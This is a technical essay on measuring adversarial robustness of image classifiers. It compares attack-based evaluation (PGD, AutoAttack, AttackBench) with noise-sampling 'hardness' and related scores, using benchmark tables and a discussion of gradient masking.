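The Mixing network ranks first under PGD, third under AutoAttack and fifth under all 17 attacks. Its robust accuracy was 6.9 points higher under PGD than under AutoAttack. For the other nine networks, the difference was between 2.2 and 3.0 points, and their order stayed the same. A weak attack therefore ranks networks well as long as it is about equally weak on all of them, and checking this requires running a stronger attack.

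The estimates seem to be stabilizing for most of these networks, since the 17 attacks lowered AutoAttack's figure by less than 0.2 points on nine of the ten. This gives some support to the second premise, but the attacks share many of their ideas, so they may all miss the same adversarial examples. Also, a stable robust accuracy at one radius shows only which images have an adversarial example within that radius. It doesn't show that the attack bounds of individual images are close to ε_min, as the comparison with hardness requires.

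*Evaluating the Evaluators*, by Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, presents AttackBench, a benchmark for attacks. The benchmark ran 102 attacks on nine networks with the same query limit. For each image, it recorded the smallest successful perturbation found by any attack, and used these to draw the lowest known curve of robust accuracy against radius. An attack's optimality score depends on the area between its own curve and this lowest one, and is perfect when the two coincide.

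An attack's score depended heavily on its implementation. The version of PGD that chooses its own step size scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. Four attacks consistently did best, and neither plain PGD nor the Carlini–Wagner attack is among them.

Baluta and colleagues took both of their attacks from a library, so the quality of their attack bounds depends on the library's code as well as on the algorithms. Repeating their test with a stronger attack would be fairly easy, because the hardness values would stay the same and only the attack bounds would need replacing.

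Measured robustness also depends on the choice of images. Xie and colleagues attacked several ImageNet networks on a million photographs from the web and found a significant gap between robustness on these photographs and on the standard test set. The photographs have no class labels, so an attack counted as successful if it changed the network's original prediction, the same criterion that hardness uses.

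The RobustBench rankings have kept changing. The best CIFAR-10 network in Xie and colleagues' 2024 selection kept 71.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, and other networks led the list by the time Pan and colleagues wrote. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that all these percentages are only upper bounds.

### Is sampling immune to gradient masking?

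Gradient masking is the most serious threat to the second premise. Under gradient masking, adversarial examples still exist, but the gradient is zero, random or misleading, so an attack that follows it fails. Defensive distillation caused this by accident (Section 1). A defence can also mask gradients by including a step with no useful derivative, or by changing the image at random before classifying it.

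PROVERO uses only labels, so a missing gradient cannot distort its results. This is an advantage over PGD, but a defence that masks gradients may also suppress random noise.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth, and the original pixels are already multiples of 0.1. The gradient is then zero almost everywhere, so PGD never leaves its random starting point. At an L∞ radius of 0.051, an attacker who doesn't need gradients can push every pixel just past the midpoint between two tenths, and rounding turns each push into a change of 0.1. A uniform random start moves only 2% of pixels past the midpoint, and in random directions.

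The attacker's change to each pixel is now about seven times the standard deviation of the random change, compared with 1.7 times without rounding. The density at this radius is therefore much lower than the attacker's real chances would suggest, and hardness overstates the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Rounding would make PGD overstate it too, but in a different way. An analyst who saw high hardness and failed PGD attacks might take them as independent confirmation of each other, although rounding caused both.

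AutoAttack includes Square Attack for this reason. Square Attack needs no gradients, but it searches, so it can build up a pattern of changes that random sampling would almost never produce.

### Ten ways to train the same network

The most direct test of the conclusion is to measure many networks under both noise and attack. In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for 229 networks covering 13 training methods, ten architectures and seven datasets. They measured average probabilistic robustness at fixed radii rather than hardness.

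The next table shows their results, as percentages, for ten versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The last column is the share of correctly classified images for which at most 1% of uniform perturbations within an L∞ radius of 0.03 cause an error.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Probabilistic robustness at radius 0.1 | Images with density of at most 1% at 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
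| Ordinary | 94.85 | 0 | 61.65 | 89.82 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17 | 0 | 82.32 | 94.90 |
| CVaR | 89.91 | about 0 | 78.62 | 92.56 |
| AT-PR | 86.35 | 44.01 | 97.01 | 98.24 |
| PGD | 83.83 | 46.34 | 96.59 | 98.01 |
| KL-PGD | 87.55 | 44.77 | 96.54 | 98.14 |
| TRADES | 83.34 | 48.99 | 96.33 | 98.22 |
| CLP | 81.47 | 49.05 | 96.29 | 97.88 |
| MART | 82.26 | 46.94 | 95.92 | 98.04 |
| ALP | 73.98 | 48.41 | 95.16 | 97.85 |

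CVaR trains on the random perturbations with the highest losses. All seven methods below it train with adversarial examples and differ mainly in the loss function. AT-PR, the only one of the seven designed for probabilistic robustness, picks adversarial examples in the middle of large regions of other adversarial examples.

Across all ten networks, probabilistic robustness at radius 0.1 and accuracy under AutoAttack have a correlation of 0.89. But this correlation comes entirely from the gap between the three networks trained without adversarial examples and the seven trained with them. Among those seven, the correlation is −0.62.

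The two measures also count different images. Probabilistic robustness excludes images that the network misclassifies before any perturbation, while accuracy under attack counts them as failures. Dividing accuracy under attack by clean accuracy corrects for this and increases the disagreement. ALP then scores highest, with 65% of its correctly classified images surviving AutoAttack, and AT-PR scores lowest, with 51%. Under random noise, AT-PR ranks first and ALP ranks last. The rank correlation between the two measures across the seven models is −0.86.

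Seven networks are too few to establish that the relationship is generally negative, especially when their noise results are all within two points of each other. It is safer to conclude that noise results can distinguish a defended network from an undefended one but do not reliably rank defended networks, which an analyst needs to do when choosing between two serious defences.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", while the reverse does not hold. At a given radius, the first part is true by definition. An image with no adversarial examples within the radius has an adversarial density of zero there, so probabilistic robustness is at least as high as robust accuracy. But high probabilistic robustness does not guarantee high robust accuracy. The network trained on uniform noise keeps the right label on 99.1% of perturbations at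 radius 0.03, yet AutoAttack fools it on every image.

The CVaR network provides some evidence in favour of sampling. It kept 33% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 0.05% for the noise-trained network, but its accuracy fell to zero under an attack that used the Carlini–Wagner loss. Gradient masking typically produces this pattern. When measured by noise sampling, the CVaR network was slightly less robust than the noise-trained one.

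### What the benchmark says about hardness itself

Probabilistic robustness at a fixed radius is only analogous to hardness, but the last column of the table is much closer to it. If density rises with the radius, an image has a density of at most 1% at radius 0.03 exactly when its hardness is at least 0.03 at a threshold of θ = 0.01. The column therefore gives the share of images whose hardness is at least 0.03, although the threshold is more lenient than the one Baluta and colleagues used to compare hardness with attacks.

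On the ordinary network, nine in ten images reach this hardness, and AutoAttack still fools the network on all of them. This roughly matches the flat-boundary model, in which hardness is several times ε_min, but it means that reading hardness as a safe distance would be badly misleading.

Among the seven networks trained with adversarial examples, the share ranges only from 97.85% to 98.24%. If Zhang and colleagues used all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the sampling error would be about 0.15 percentage points for each network, so these shares barely distinguish one defence from another. A radius of 0.03 is too small to tell them apart. Finding each image's hardness would mean raising the radius until the density passed the threshold, which would show larger differences between the networks. Nobody appears to have done this, though the benchmark's code is public and already measures density.

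Robust accuracy is zero for both undefended networks, the ordinary one and the noise-trained one, so it cannot show which has the larger ε_min. The higher ranking that noise gives the noise-trained network may be correct, because Ford and colleagues found that training on noise also moved the nearest errors farther away. A fair test of hardness should therefore compare it with the bounds that attacks give on ε_min, as well as with success rates at one radius.

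### Training against random failure

*PRBench* suggests that density and distance do not always move together, so training a network to resist noise may not protect it from attacks. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* found them moving in opposite directions when it compared four versions of a wide residual network on CIFAR-10. The paper's two noise radii are about 0.03 and 0.1 when converted to ordinary pixel values. The table gives accuracy on test images in per cent.

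| Training | No perturbation | Noise, radius 0.03 | Noise, radius 0.1 | PGD, radius 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9 | 89.4 | 57.6 | 0.0 |
| Noise, radius 0.03 | 92.2 | 92.4 | 76.0 | 0.2 |
| Noise, radius 0.1 | 87.9 | 88.1 | 89.9 | 3.0 |
| PGD examples, radius 0.03 | 88.1 | 88.1 | 86.1 | 40.1 |

The network trained on noise of radius 0.1 beats the PGD-trained one by 3.8 points under that noise, but loses to it by 37 points under attack.

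In *PRBench*, PGD training protected networks from noise better than noise training did. The results here differ mostly because of what each network was trained on. The network trained on noise of radius 0.03 keeps about 82% of its clean accuracy at radius 0.1 (76.0/92.2), which matches the 82.3% in *PRBench*. Noise training beats PGD training at the larger radius only when it uses noise of that size. At radius 0.03, its lead comes entirely from higher clean accuracy, since neither network loses any accuracy to the noise.

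The ranking of the two networks may reverse in average accuracy without reversing in hardness. A noise-trained network misclassifies many images under some noise perturbations but not others, which is rare for a PGD-trained network (Section 4). An image misclassified under 2% of perturbations barely lowers average accuracy, but it fails a threshold of θ = 0.001. Hardness might therefore still favour the PGD-trained network, but the published averages aren't enough to tell.

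*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* provides a cleaner comparison, because both methods it compares train with adversarial perturbations. The new method draws perturbations by combining gradient steps with random noise, and gives less weight to those with the highest loss. The table compares it with standard PGD training on each combination of dataset and network, with results again in per cent.

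| Dataset and network | Probabilistic robustness at scale 0.2, PGD training | Same, new method | Accuracy under PGD, PGD training | Same, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 77.03 | 80.62 | 45.80 | 32.53 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-50-2 | 79.98 | 82.19 | 46.54 | 31.94 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 46.90 | 59.78 | 22.48 | 17.50 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-50-2 | 58.99 | 67.12 | 24.04 | 17.26 |

In all four cases, resistance to noise rose, while accuracy under attack fell by 5 to 15 points. The paper calls this a "nominal decrease", but that description hardly fits a network that lost almost a third of its accuracy under attack.

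The loss seems to come from the way the method generates its perturbations, although the paper attributes it to the weighting, which stops training from concentrating on extreme cases. In the paper's own results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, removing the weights left accuracy under PGD almost unchanged, at 32.15%, and adding them to standard PGD training made no difference either.

The same paper includes networks trained with the fast gradient sign method. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 version kept its label on 88.9% of perturbations at scale 0.1, compared with 49.8% for an ordinary network and 95.3% for a PGD-trained one. A PGD attack reduced its accuracy to 0.01%, even though the noise results alone would make it look only slightly less robust than the PGD-trained network.

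These experiments matter because, even if hardness ranked existing networks well, a developer could train a network to score higher on it without making attacks any harder. Attack-based scores can also mislead, because a defence can mask gradients, but anyone can expose the masking by running a better attack. The hardness score would be correct even though the network was still vulnerable.

### The dimension of class regions

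Some evidence across networks gives more support to the idea behind hardness, that the amount of wrongly labelled space is related to the distance to it. Salvatore and colleagues studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. Most of these images look like noise to a person.

To explore such a region, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network was confident of the class. They repeated this many times and measured how many dimensions the resulting images filled, using the participation ratio:

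dimension = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where each λ is the variance of the images along one of their principal directions. Ten equal variances and no others give a dimension of 10, while one variance much larger than the rest gives a dimension close to 1.

Real CIFAR-10 images of one class had a dimension of about 10. An ordinary network's region for a class had about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region this large comes close to every image, which would explain why adversarial examples are always nearby. Their theory predicts that robust networks have regions with fewer dimensions, and they found a clear negative correlation between dimension and robust accuracy across 18 networks. The regions of the most robust networks had around 250 dimensions. Random starting points were also farther from the region when its dimension was lower.

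This supports hardness only by analogy, because the dimension describes a region across the whole space of images, while density describes the immediate surroundings of one image. A region can also have high dimension but little volume. The tiny cube of adversarial examples in Section 2 has all 784 dimensions, but random sampling would never hit it. Salvatore and colleagues also found their images by following gradients, so a network that masks its gradients could distort the measurement.

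The relationship is also loose for individual classes. One network with 43% robust accuracy had class dimensions ranging from about 1,400 to over 3,000.

### Other scores that need no attack

Hardness is not the only attempt to measure robustness without running an attack. CLEVER, which Weng, Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2018, also samples random points around an image, but it looks at slopes instead of labels. For each wrong label, it divides the correct label's lead by an estimate of the steepest rate at which that lead can shrink nearby:

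score = lead in logits / steepest slope within the radius

If the correct label leads a wrong one by 6, and that lead can shrink by at most 30 per unit of distance, the label cannot change to the wrong one within a distance of 0.2. The CLEVER score is the smallest such distance over all wrong labels. The lead's steepest slope is unknown, so CLEVER records the largest slope in each of many batches of random points, then uses extreme value theory to estimate the maximum. Weng and colleagues found that the scores were consistent with the perturbation sizes that strong attacks needed.

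Ian Goodfellow, who helped develop the fast gradient sign method, objected the same year that gradient masking breaks this procedure. If a network's gradient is zero at nearly every sampled point, the estimated slope is close to zero and the score becomes very large, even when an adversarial example is nearby. CLEVER is supposed to estimate a lower bound on ε_min, but its estimate can be far too high, so it gives no security guarantee.

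In their reply, *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), Weng and colleagues replaced the step that blocks the gradient with a smooth approximation when calculating slopes. They demonstrated this on a DenseNet trained on ImageNet, with a non-differentiable step applied to its input. The method works if the analyst knows which step blocks the gradient, but it doesn't restore the guarantee, because random points can still miss the steepest slope.

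Goodfellow's specific objection does not apply to hardness, which never uses a gradient, but his general objection does. Both scores assume that random points near an image show what an attacker would find there, so both can miss a narrow adversarial region. Hardness, at least, is not claimed to be a lower bound on ε_min.

Two later scores don't use perturbations. *ROBY* (2020) compares how far apart a network places images of different classes with how tightly it groups images of the same class. On ten networks, its scores matched the success rates of a strong gradient-based attack and took about 1% of the computing time. *RDI* (2025) uses a similar comparison of distances within and between classes, and reports a stronger correlation with attack success rates and a running time about one-thirtieth of PGD's.

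Neither result is direct evidence about hardness, since both scores depend on how a network arranges ordinary images rather than on how it responds to noise. But *ROBY* and *RDI* were tested on comparing whole networks, the task for which Baluta and colleagues recommend hardness. A new test of hardness should include both scores, because they take seconds to compute while hardness needs millions of samples, so hardness would be preferable only if it ranked networks better.
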